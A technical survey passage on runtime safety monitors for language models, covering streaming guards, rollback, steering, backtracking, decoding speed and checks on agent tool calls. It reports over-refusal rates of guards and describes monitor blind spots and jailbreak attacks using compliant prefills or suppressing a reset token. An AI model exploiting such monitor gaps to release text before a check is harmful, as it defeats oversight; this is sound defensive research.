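### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

In *SentGuard*, the server collects tokens until a sentence is complete, then passes the whole response so far to the guard, a model with 4 billion parameters. While the guard checks it, the generator writes the next sentence into the hidden buffer. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has approved it.

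Across five benchmarks, the guard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. It also flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses at some point, and up to 15.2% on individual benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged an average of about 70% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 9.3% of safe responses at some point. One of the benchmarks comes from the same project as the guard's training data, but the guard also led on average across the other four.

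Much of the early detection comes from training on partial responses. On one benchmark, the full method flagged 89% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while a version trained only on complete responses flagged 61%.

The software ends a "sentence" at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, even inside a decimal number, so these "sentences" average about 10 tokens and two of them are roughly 20.

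Counting from the start of the response is also the wrong measure for a buffer. If a response turns harmful in its eighth sentence and the guard flags that sentence, the user sees nothing harmful, yet the response doesn't count as detected within two sentences. A response does count if its first sentence is harmful and the guard flags only the second, even though the server has already released the first. The guard flagged about 80% of unsafe responses at the first sentence and another 10% at the second, when the first was already released. *SentGuard*'s results don't show how many of those released sentences were harmful.

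### What the checks cost in time

*SentGuard* compares three ways of scheduling the guard. Let N be the number of tokens in the response, v the generator's speed in tokens per second, M the number of sentences and D the time per check. If the guard checks the complete response once, the total time is

T_end = N/v + D

If the generator pauses after every sentence and waits for the verdict, it is

T_pause = N/v + M·D

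If the guard checks each sentence while the generator writes the next, it is

T_parallel = N/v + (M − 1)·Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Δ is the time a check continues after the next sentence has been written. The final D is included because there is no text left to write during the last check.

The average response in the test has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check takes 36 ms. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the response takes 160/50 = 3.2 seconds to write and one sentence takes 200 ms. Each check finishes before the next sentence is complete, so Δ is zero.

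| Method | First text appears | Response complete |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause at each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking at the end and checking in parallel take the same total time, but the user waits 3.24 seconds for the first words in one case and 0.24 seconds in the other. (All four rows leave out the time the model needs to read the prompt.)

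The checks keep up with the writing at speeds up to about 278 tokens per second, at which a 10-token sentence takes 36 ms to write. At 320 tokens per second, Δ is 4.75 ms and the formula gives a total overhead of 107 ms, although the paper reports 102.5 ms. Pausing to check each sentence would add 576 ms.

These figures are calculated from averages, not measured on a live service. Sentences vary in length, and an opening such as "However," may take less time to generate than the guard takes to check it. A long block of code with none of the four punctuation marks would stay in the buffer until it ended.

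### Cutting the response back to an earlier token

A server that only stops the response leaves the user with a fragment. Rollback removes the faulty part and lets the model continue from an earlier token.

To restart from an earlier token, the server has to cut back both the text and the key-value cache, which stores numbers for every token the model has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. A token's cache entries depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the server cuts after token c, it can keep the entries for tokens 1 to c and delete the rest. The model can then compute the probabilities for token c + 1 and continue without reprocessing the prompt.

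In the medicine example, the dangerous dose begins at token 25, monitor B fires at token 30, and the model writes two more tokens before it stops. The server cuts back to token 24, discarding eight tokens. If the buffer holds at least eight, the user notices only a short pause. A monitor that adds up evidence across tokens must also reset its sum to its value at token 24. Otherwise, evidence from the discarded tokens could trigger it again on harmless text.

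A model that always picks the most probable token would write the same dose again, so the server then has to change something. It can draw the next tokens at random, steer the model by shifting its activations, add an instruction, or replace the rest of the answer with a refusal.

### Restarting at the alarm keeps the mistake

Restarting from the token where the alarm fired is simplest, but by then the text usually contains the mistake, and the model treats it as part of its own answer. If the model has written that Paris is the capital of the United States, later tokens have to build on that claim or contradict it.

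Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes read the activations of Llama 2 7B after each token. When the average probe score crossed a threshold, the system went back 10 tokens and rewrote the answer from there with steering. The TruthfulQA score below is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

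| Intervention | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Steer from the alarm onwards | 62.1% |
| Decide from the question alone, before the answer | 72.6% |
| Go back 10 tokens, then steer | 80.6% |
| Go back to the beginning, then steer | 81.6% |
| Let the answer finish, then decide and start over | 82.0% |

Steering from the alarm onwards did worse than leaving the model alone. Among rollbacks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, longer ones generally worked better.

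Waiting for part of the answer before deciding also worked better than deciding from the question. Rollback lets a monitor wait for better evidence, because generation can restart from a point before the alarm. The method in the last row waits longest, and every answer that starts over takes about twice as much generation.

The 10-token result is weaker evidence for short rollbacks than it looks. At the threshold that produced the 80.6% figure, about three quarters of the alarms came within the first 10 tokens, so most of the 10-token rollbacks went back to the beginning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes 500 tokens into a long answer.

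### Recovery by restart position

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested restarts in long reasoning. They took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced positions, and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the traces they show, many continuations from the early cuts reached the right answer, but at some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low for all later cuts.

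A restart after that drop mostly leads back to a wrong answer. This would fit a model that has passed its commitment point, but part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The retained text and its continuation must fit within the original token limit, so a late cut also leaves the model fewer tokens to recover. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the drop with example traces and do not report an average over all traces, so there is no general figure for how far back a restart must go.

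The commitment point varies widely between models. Going by the ranges Scalena and colleagues measured, a restart at token 400 of a 1,000-token trace would usually come before gpt-oss-20b has committed to an answer and well after Gemma 4 has. Based on the median delay of their gpt-oss-20b probe on MATH-500, going back 90 tokens from the alarm in a trace of that length would reach the commitment point only about half the time.

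A monitor that steers the model still needs to be able to go back to an earlier point in the text. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Zur and colleagues that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still show uncertainty.

### Finding the restart position during generation

A live system has to choose how far back to go without knowing how the response would have ended. If the monitor uses CUSUM, the system can use the last token at which the running sum was zero as an estimate of the last healthy token. In the earlier seven-token example, the sum was last zero at token 4 and the alarm came at token 7, so the system would correctly keep the first four tokens, since the failure began at token 5. With noisier scores the estimate can miss by many tokens, and it is safer to go back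 somewhat too far than not far enough.

Jeon and colleagues instead train a small network to choose among the paragraph breaks. During training, they restart each failed trace from several breaks and reward the breaks that more often lead to the right answer. The network needs no labels for where the mistake occurred. It scores each break using only the question and the text up to that point, so a live monitor could compute the scores as the text arrives. The paper, however, applies the method to finished responses.

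Redirecting the model by inserting "Wait", "Hmm" or "Solve with a different way." into its own text hardly changed the success rate, and neither did inserting the unrelated word "turtle". The same instructions worked much better when the system closed the model's turn and presented them as a new message from the user.

The complete method raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six sets of mathematics problems. The unassisted models had 32 attempts per problem, while those using the method had 16, each with at most one correction. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers, because the inserted message includes an instruction to resolve the problem concisely, and an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Stopping early can also keep such an attempt from being counted as wrong without correcting any mistake in the reasoning.

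The restart position is easier to find when software can check each step exactly. In *REPOT* (2026), a model writes a solution as a program of moves. A checker replays the moves until one fails, and the model continues from the last valid state. An experimental version discards the program and starts again if less than 15% of it is valid, because weaker models did better with a new attempt than with a repair when only a short beginning was valid. In a 20-move program, it would start again after an error in the third move but repair the program after an error in the tenth.

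The model can also choose how far to go back. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), it emits one token for the type of safety violation and another for the distance. If the last 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are unsafe, it can discard those 20 and keep the other 980. This saves text only if the beginning is sound. If the whole answer follows from a decision to help with a harmful request, going back 20 tokens leaves that decision in place.

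### Models that discard their own text

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to restart their answers without an outside monitor. The model can emit a reset token at any point, and the server then shows the user only the text that follows it. The unsafe text stays in the model's context, so the model can use it when writing the correction. Rolling back the cache would erase that text.

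The training has two stages. In the first, the model sees the unsafe beginning of an answer followed by a reset and a safe answer, and learns to produce the reset and the safe part. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer a reset that leads from unsafe to safe text, and to avoid one that abandons a safe answer. After the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to 1,033 safety prompts, compared with 49.9% after the second stage.

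After both stages, 1.5% of Llama's responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 6.1%.) For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama's score on a test of general helpfulness improved slightly, and Gemma's did not fall much.

The method also cut the success rate of attacks that start Llama's answer with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", from 85% to 2.6%. An attack designed to suppress the reset token still succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 73% against the model without resets.

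On these safety prompts, half of Llama's responses contained a reset, even though the comparison model gave unsafe responses only 5.2% of the time. Some resets probably discarded harmless text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Users waited an average of one second longer for the first useful token, and the server delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of the added delay and the drop in throughput, with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

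The results assume that the user never sees the discarded text. A streaming service would need a buffer to hide it, possibly a large one. At 10 ms per token, an average extra wait of one second corresponds to about 100 tokens per response, or 200 per reset, since only half of the responses contain a reset. The true number is probably lower, because a busy server takes longer per token, but a 20-token buffer would be too small for many resets.

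### Steering only when it is likely to help

Steering can do harm if it is too strong or comes at the wrong time. When Cheng and colleagues raised the steering strength from 60 to 100, the share of truthful answers rose from 94% to 98%, but the share of informative answers fell from 86% to 19%.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method called MERA that calculates the strength from the predicted error. A linear probe with weights w estimates the error from the activations h as w · h. If the estimate is at or below a threshold α, the method does nothing. Otherwise it adds the smallest shift that brings the estimate down to α:

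v = (α − w · h) / ‖w‖² · w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (0.5, 0.5), the predicted error is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. With α = 0.4, the shift is −0.3 · w = (−0.18, −0.24), which moves the activations to (0.32, 0.26) and lowers the predicted error to 0.4. A false alarm just above the threshold would shift the activations only slightly, so it does less harm than a false alarm that ends the response.

The predicted error may fall without the real error falling, so the method also tests each threshold on n labelled examples. With K candidate thresholds and an accepted failure probability of δ, it steers only if accuracy on these examples improves by more than

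√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With ten thresholds and δ = 1%, the improvement must exceed 12.3 percentage points with 250 examples and 6.2 points with 1,000. If no threshold passes, the method never steers on that task.

MERA's gains varied widely in tests on six small models. It removed up to 87% of a model's errors on a spam-detection task. On two sets of questions from the MMLU knowledge benchmark, 19 of 24 results showed no change, mostly because no threshold had passed. Two were slightly negative.

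All these tasks end in a single label, so they don't show whether the method can correct a long answer that has already gone wrong. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared MERA with its own method on toxic text. The two methods had a similar trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving knowledge on one Gemma model, and MERA's was worse in the other settings.

We don't yet know whether early warnings of repetition loops lead to successful corrections. De Negri and colleagues published their probes with thresholds for three false-alarm budgets, so that an operator can use them to stop, steer or resample a response, but they haven't yet tested whether doing so prevents the loop.

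### What false alarms and repeated attempts cost

A false alarm that ends the response deprives the user of a good answer, whereas one that causes a rollback delays it. With a 200 ms delay at 10 ms per token, the model writes 19 tokens after the alarm. Rolling back a further 10 means rewriting 29 tokens, which takes 0.29 seconds. An operator may therefore accept more false alarms from a monitor that triggers rollbacks than from one that triggers refusals, provided the new text is as good as the old.

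At the threshold used for Cheng and colleagues' main result, the monitor raised 407 alarms on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Without the monitor, the model answered about 271 of the 817 untruthfully, so at least a third of the alarms interrupted truthful answers. With the monitor, the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 85.8%, so some answers that had been both true and informative probably became vague.

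A new attempt can also set off the same false alarm. If the monitor reacts mainly to the prompt, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did, resampling the answer does little to change the monitor's verdict, so the system needs a limit on the number of attempts.

Retrying after an alarm can expose users to more harmful text than refusing, even when every alarm is correct. Suppose half of a model's answers to a dangerous prompt are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those and never flags a safe one. On the first attempt, 50% of answers are safe, 5% are harmful but pass, and 45% set off the alarm. If the service refuses after an alarm, users receive harmful text in 5% of cases. If it keeps resampling until an answer passes, the share rises to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, because each new attempt may produce a harmful answer that the monitor misses. If it retries once and then refuses, the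 share is 7.25%.

None of this helps once text has left the buffer. The server can remove the text from the screen, as DeepSeek did in the Weibo example, but the user may already have read or copied it. A program receiving the stream may also have acted on it. In the medicine example, a corrected dose that appears two seconds later helps only if the user is still looking at the screen.

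## How the decoding method changes the available time

The decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text, affects how much warning is possible, while buffers and rollback determine what happens after an alarm. The decoding method influences how predictable the rest of a response is and how many tokens the model writes before a stop takes effect.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

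Because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same response, apart from small numerical differences between runs. With sampling, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours probable tokens. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the token's probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the first token.

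A greedy response has only one continuation, so a perfect forecast could be certain from the first token. With sampling, the same beginning can end well or badly. Let q_t be the share of continuations that fail after the first t tokens, which is roughly what StreamGuard was trained to estimate for harmful text. This risk is the average of the risks after each possible next token w:

q_t = Σ_w p(w) · q_t,w

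If the next token has a 50% chance of making failure certain and otherwise leads to a good answer, even the best possible monitor can only estimate the risk of failure at 50% until the model samples that token.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they had GPT-3.5 write a response. At every position in it, they tried each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per response, far too many for a live monitor.

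In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. A monitor that waits for certainty gets no warning if the failure is the false statement, because that statement begins at token 34. If the failure is the wrong final answer, the warning is the number of tokens from token 34 to that answer.

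In a physics question, the model's equation gave the correct 8.9 m/s², but the model then wrote 9.8. For the first digit, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. Greedy decoding makes this mistake every time, while sampling makes it about half the time.

A monitor can still act on a 54% risk of failure if forks with that risk are rare enough. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 responses reach such a fork, 54 of them go wrong, and all other responses are healthy. Stopping all 100 just before the fork prevents 54 failures and interrupts 46 of the 946 healthy responses, or 4.9%, which is within a 5% false-alarm limit. If 200 responses reach the fork at the same risk, stopping them all interrupts 10.3% of the healthy ones, so the monitor can stop only about half of the 200 without exceeding the limit.

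Bigelow and colleagues found at least one fork, or abrupt change, in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and 27% on grade-school mathematics, but in no responses to a simple coin-flip task. In most responses without a fork, the model favoured one answer throughout.

Some of the smaller changes in probability in that study were probably noise from using only 30 continuations. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 continuations per alternative. The probabilities of the final answers now stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed sharply at a few forks, sometimes within one token.

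The best possible forecast hardly improves between forks, and if a monitor misses a fork, its forecast can be badly out of date. With 30 continuations, estimates near forks misplaced about 7% of the probability when sampling every fourth token and 16% when sampling every sixteenth. These tests covered 100 multiple-choice questions with fairly short responses, so forks may be distributed differently in long answers or open-ended text.

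### Why a higher temperature reduces loops

Sampling can also help a model avoid getting stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME mathematics problems, at temperatures from 0 to 1. All of them looped at low temperatures, and did so less as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

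The difference between the two OpenThinker figures suggests that the smaller model learned its teacher's behaviour imperfectly. To study how imperfect learning causes loops, the team trained small models to find a path through a network. At a junction with five paths, the training examples took the correct path 50% of the time, took one of the four wrong paths 20%, and returned to the start 30%.

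A model that can't distinguish the five paths splits their combined 70% probability evenly, giving each path 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable single move. With greedy decoding, the model keeps going back, even though the examples favoured the correct path.

At a temperature of 1, the model leaves the junction 70% of the time, which breaks the loop. But it can't identify the correct path, so it tries many wrong ones. Its responses averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times as many as a perfect learner would need, and it reached the goal in 72% of cases. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. In a second version of the task, where the model's learned probabilities were only slightly wrong, a temperature of 1 brought the response length back to normal.

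### Leads measured under greedy decoding

A lead measured on greedy responses may not hold for a service that samples. Some beginnings that always end in a loop under greedy decoding can escape it under sampling, so an early alarm that was correct in the greedy test is sometimes false. If the operator raises the threshold to stay within the false-alarm budget, the alarm comes later.

A monitor is also less useful when failures are rarer. Suppose it warns of 60% of loops and interrupts 5% of responses that don't loop. If 30% of responses loop, it gives 180 useful warnings and 35 false alarms per 1,000 responses. If 3% loop, it gives 18 useful warnings and about 49 false alarms.

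De Negri and colleagues tested their loop probes at a temperature near 0.7, so the probes avoid this problem if the service uses a similar temperature. Oladri and colleagues predicted reasoning that never finishes under greedy decoding, and Xie and colleagues tested cutting loops short at temperature zero. An operator who samples should repeat the calibration and timing tests at the live service's temperature.

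### Several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing the distribution of its responses. As Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Speculative Decoding via Hybrid Drafting and Rollback-Aware Branch Parallelism*, a small draft model first proposes several tokens. The large model then processes them all in a single pass and computes its own probability for each. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts it with probability

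min(1, p / q)

A token with a draft probability of 0.8 and a large-model probability of 0.6 has a 0.6/0.8, or 75%, chance of acceptance. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. If the system accepts the whole draft, the large model adds one more token. Under greedy decoding, the system accepts a drafted token only if it matches the large model's first choice.

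If the large model accepts each of m drafted tokens independently with the same probability α, a pass yields on average

(1 − αᵐ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

tokens. With eight drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 85%, that is about 5.1.

If a pass takes 30 ms, including drafting, and yields 5 tokens, the average time per token is 6 ms. A stop that takes 200 ms then lets through ⌈200/6⌉ − 1 = 33 further tokens, compared with 6 if each pass yields one token. Without a buffer, the required lead rises from 7 tokens to 34.

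Each pass releases a burst of five tokens, so the number released after an alarm depends on where in the burst the alarm falls. Six more passes finish within 200 ms of the alarm and add 30 tokens. If the alarm falls on the first token of a burst, the other four tokens in that burst also go out, for a total of 34.

The number of tokens that can follow an alarm rises further when the text is predictable. If the large model accepts all eight drafted tokens in every pass, each pass yields nine tokens and the number can reach 62. Repetition loops are likely to come close to this maximum, because a draft model can easily predict copied text. A loop may therefore be generated faster than the normal text before it, in which case an operator who uses the average speed would underestimate how many tokens of warning the monitor needs.

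Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*, measured overall speedups of 2.53 and 2.67 times on two small Qwen models with greedy decoding, compared with 1.97 and 2.54 times for an existing method, EAGLE-3. At 2.5 times the speed, a model takes 4 ms per token instead of 10. If stopping it takes 200 ms, the monitor then needs 50 tokens of warning instead of 20.

### Where to check speculative tokens

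The safest place for a monitor is after the large model accepts draft tokens and before the server sends them to the user. The server can hold the accepted tokens, score them together, and send only those before the first flagged token. For example, if the monitor flags the third of five tokens, the user receives only the first two.

A guard model should score the burst in one pass. The 8-billion-parameter guard from the StreamGuard tests takes 9.5 ms per decision, so scoring five tokens one after another would take 47.5 ms, longer than the 30 ms until the next burst.

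A linear probe can use activations that the large model has already computed while checking the draft. The last token of each burst is an exception because the system samples it at the end of the pass, so its activations don't exist until the next pass. The server has to hold this token for another 30 ms or release it unscored. A monitor that adds up evidence must ignore rejected tokens, since they don't appear in the response.

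Checking the draft before the large model accepts it would raise alarms earlier, but some would be about text that the system then discards. The gain in time is also small. Yu and colleagues split the large model into stages that work on different tokens at once. With eight stages, a monitor could read a drafted token about eight steps before the system confirms it, but each step takes roughly an eighth of a normal pass. The eight tokens of notice therefore last about one normal pass, or 30 ms in the example above.

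### Text that doesn't grow from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step the model predicts every missing token, keeps some of its predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. Suppose 400 mg is a dangerous dose in this illustration:

```
step 1   The  _____  ____  is  ___  mg  _____
step 2   The  _____  dose  is  ___  mg  daily
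step 3   The  _____  dose  is  400  mg  daily
step 4   The  usual  dose  is  400  mg  daily
```

The dangerous number is the fifth token in the sentence but the sixth that the model writes. An alarm after step 2 comes one step before the onset, when the monitor has already seen text on both sides of the number's position. "Tokens before the onset" could mean tokens in sentence order or in writing order, and neither count gives the time available. For such a model, the lead should be counted in steps and converted to milliseconds.

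Real models fall between the two orders. According to *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), Google's DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right but often fixes large groups of tokens at once. It also finishes after a small fraction of the 48 steps it may use, so a monitor has few chances to intervene. The model's confidence when it fixed a token predicted correctness in mathematics but not in factual recall, so an alarm based on that confidence would probably miss factual errors.

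Writing out of order can cause errors. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compared decoding rules on grade-school mathematics problems. Rules that filled only the leftmost open positions were 3 to 46 percentage points more accurate than rules that filled whichever positions the model was most confident about. Writing several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. If developers adopt the more accurate rules, the lead in tokens will again be a roughly accurate measure of the time available to interrupt the model.

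Diffusion models can also generate text very quickly. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 1,009 tokens per second for the commercial diffusion model Mercury 2, compared with 89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At these average speeds, Mercury 2 would generate 201 more tokens during a 200 ms stop, and Haiku would generate 17. A buffer large enough to hold these tokens would delay the user by only about 0.2 seconds with either model. A service that sends text only in complete blocks already has such a buffer.

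### Monitors for diffusion models

Researchers have built several monitors for diffusion models, but none of the published tests described here measures how long the alarm comes before the onset. Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe at every step of four open models. When the probe's score stayed close to its decision boundary for too many steps, a larger probe made the decision. On one safety dataset, the best version scored an F1 of 83 to 90 out of 100, depending on the model.

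The labels in this test describe the user's prompts, not the responses, and the monitor decides after it has seen all the steps. The test therefore shows that the intermediate steps help classify a prompt, but it doesn't measure how early the monitor could warn of harmful text.

Three papers on detecting false statements have a similar limitation, because they test whether a response contains a hallucination but not how early a monitor could have stopped it. *DynHD* (2026) uses changes in uncertainty over the steps, and *DeMTS* (2026) combines the uncertainty at every position and step with the finished response. *TRE* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training, and warns that detectors designed for ordinary models may work less well on diffusion models.

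Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, came closer to a real-time monitor. They trained diffusion models to predict an end-of-text marker at every blank position in a harmful passage, so the marker's probability serves as a warning at each step. In one example, a model began by agreeing to explain smuggling, then filled the rest of the response with end-of-text markers.

Jeung and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the model if this probability exceeds 90% at the first blank position in the first step. The rule made refusals six times faster on 520 harmful prompts and wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 80% made refusals 19.3 times faster but caused more wrong refusals. An alarm at the first step comes before any text exists, so it depends only on the prompt. For alarms later in the response, they show examples but don't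 report how early the alarms come on average.

A diffusion model can also repair text without discarding everything after the mistake. The method in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks the first block of text, turns the flagged positions back into blanks and has the model refill them while steering it towards safer text. It runs this check only once to save time, so it can't catch harm that first appears in a later block.

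### Several lines at once

*LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes several lines in parallel. Each line grows from left to right, but the model can start a line before it has finished the one above. In every round it predicts the next token of each open line, writes the tokens it is confident about and holds back the others. It can't change a token once it has written it.

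Waiting matters when one line depends on another. In one example, the third line had to copy a result from the second. On a fixed schedule, the model reached that position three rounds before the result existed, wrote a 5 instead of a 7, and finished after 14 rounds with the wrong answer. When it was allowed to wait, it finished correctly in 20 rounds. Writing one token at a time took 41.

The version that could wait solved 96.5% of 200 such problems in an average of 28.9 rounds. An earlier line-parallel model with a fixed schedule solved 78.5% in 25.6 rounds, and an ordinary model solved all of them in 64.8. All three models had only 482 million parameters, and all had received extra training for the task.

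The rule for holding tokens back is similar to a monitor that acts before the onset, but it responds to high uncertainty by delaying a token instead of ending the response. It has the same weakness as other confidence-based alarms. When a needed result is missing, the model often copies the most recent visible number, and if it does so confidently, a loose threshold lets the error through.

Nobody appears to have tested a separate runtime monitor on LatLM. Such a test would have to record the time per round and the round in which each token appears, because an error in line 3 can appear before line 2 is finished. In a small speed test, LatLM took 2.54 ms per token with waiting, and the ordinary model took 3.59 ms. At those speeds, a monitor that takes 200 ms to stop the model would let through about 78 tokens from LatLM, spread over several lines, compared with 55 from the ordinary model.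 If the service shows the lines in reading order, it has to hold back line 3 until line 2 is complete, which gives the monitor extra time to check line 3.

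## Tool calls and multi-step agents

A tool call is only text until other software runs it, whatever decoding method produced it, so a system can wait for the complete call, check it, and run it only if it passes. The monitor then needs no advance warning, but the agent has to pause at every call. Some recent work on faster agents removes that pause.

### Checking a call before it runs

Suppose an agent writes a 40-token payment call in which the wrong amount starts at token 30. The model takes 10 ms per token, and the monitor needs 200 ms to stop the model. If the payment software runs the call as soon as token 40 appears, an alarm at token 30 is 100 ms too late. It would have to come by token 20, ten tokens before the wrong amount starts. If the software holds the complete call until the monitor approves it, even an alarm at token 40 is early enough.

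The length of the pause depends on the check. A large hosted model that takes 3.2 seconds per verdict adds 64 seconds to a task with 20 calls. Fixed rules can be over a thousand times faster. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such rules on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to control a computer. The rules check whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the given options. Together they caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The median check took 2.55 ms, although the first check of a new program can take seconds because the system has to read its help text.

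All the false alarms came from the option check, mostly because help texts are incomplete or hard to parse. When the checker ignored one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. At that rate, an agent that issues 20 valid commands would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. A false alarm here is more tolerable than one that cuts off an answer, because the agent can rewrite the command and try again. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the other two checks, and issuing a warning for a doubtful option. In the test, those two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands, but only because half of the invalid commands had one of those two faults.

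Many invalid commands do little damage because the computer rejects them with an error message that the agent can read, but file edits can go wrong without any error. Some agents specify an edit by line number, so if someone has added a line higher up in the file, the edit changes the wrong lines. In Althoubi's test, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never corrupted a file silently as long as the software required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones. A more flexible version, which also accepts a close match if it is clearly the best one, made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a looser rule.

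These rules check an action's form but not its purpose, so a correctly written command that deletes the wrong customer's records passes all of them. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the checks. The test errors were artificial, and the small sample of real model output (42 commands and 9 edits) contained no errors, so the share of real mistakes the rules would catch is unknown.

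### Starting a tool before the model has called it

When an agent waits for each tool call to finish, its model sits idle. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by adapting speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next tool call while the main model is still writing, and the software starts the tool immediately. If the main model then makes the same call, the result may already be available. Otherwise, the software discards the result and runs the call the main model made.

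Let the main model take G seconds to write a call, the small model g seconds to guess it, and the tool T seconds to run. Without speculation, N calls take

N · (G + T)

If the guess is right in a fraction α of cases, they take on average

N · [ α · max(G, g + T) + (1 − α) · (G + T) ]

The maximum is there because the system has to wait for both the tool's result and the main model's confirmation. In this example, G is 2 seconds, g is 0.4 and T is 1.5. Each letter in the timeline below stands for a tenth of a second.

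```
time (s)       0         1         2         3

without speculation
main model     MMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMM
tool                               TTTTTTTTTTTTTTT

with a correct guess
main model     MMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMMM
small model    SSSS
tool               TTTTTTTTTTTTTTT
```

The result is available after 3.5 seconds without speculation and after 2 seconds with a correct guess. If 80% of guesses are correct, the average is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 3.5 = 2.3 seconds. Speculation can never double the speed, because it saves at most the duration of the shorter of the two overlapping stages.

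Nichols and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b as the main model and stand-in tools that returned stored results after a set delay of 0.5 to 3 seconds. The best small model guessed about 80% of calls correctly, and agents finished 6% to 21% sooner.

Speculation moves the monitor's release point earlier. In the timeline, the tool starts 1.6 seconds before the main model finishes its call, or 80 tokens at 20 ms per token. The monitor therefore has to check the small model's guess before the tool starts. Even then, one guess in five runs a tool call that the main model never makes, and some test settings launched up to nine guesses at once.

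Nichols and colleagues limit speculation to tools that take few resources to run and don't change anything, such as web search and reading files, because a wrong guess then wastes only a little computing time. They exclude tools that change state unless the change can be undone, and they leave ways of undoing changes for future work. A wrong guess at a payment, for example, would send money that the agent never decided to send. Even a web search can do harm, because it sends its query to another company. A wrong guess that includes a patient's name discloses the name even if the agent never uses the result.

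*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for voice assistants that start working before the user has finished speaking. The developers label each tool by hand as read-only or state-changing. Read-only calls can start immediately, but the system holds state-changing calls until a commit point. This comes when the user has finished and the model has either moved on to a new call or paused, which indicates that it has no more corrections to make. Until then, the model can change or remove a held call. If a user says "Send it to Anna, no, to Anne", the system can correct the recipient before sending anything.

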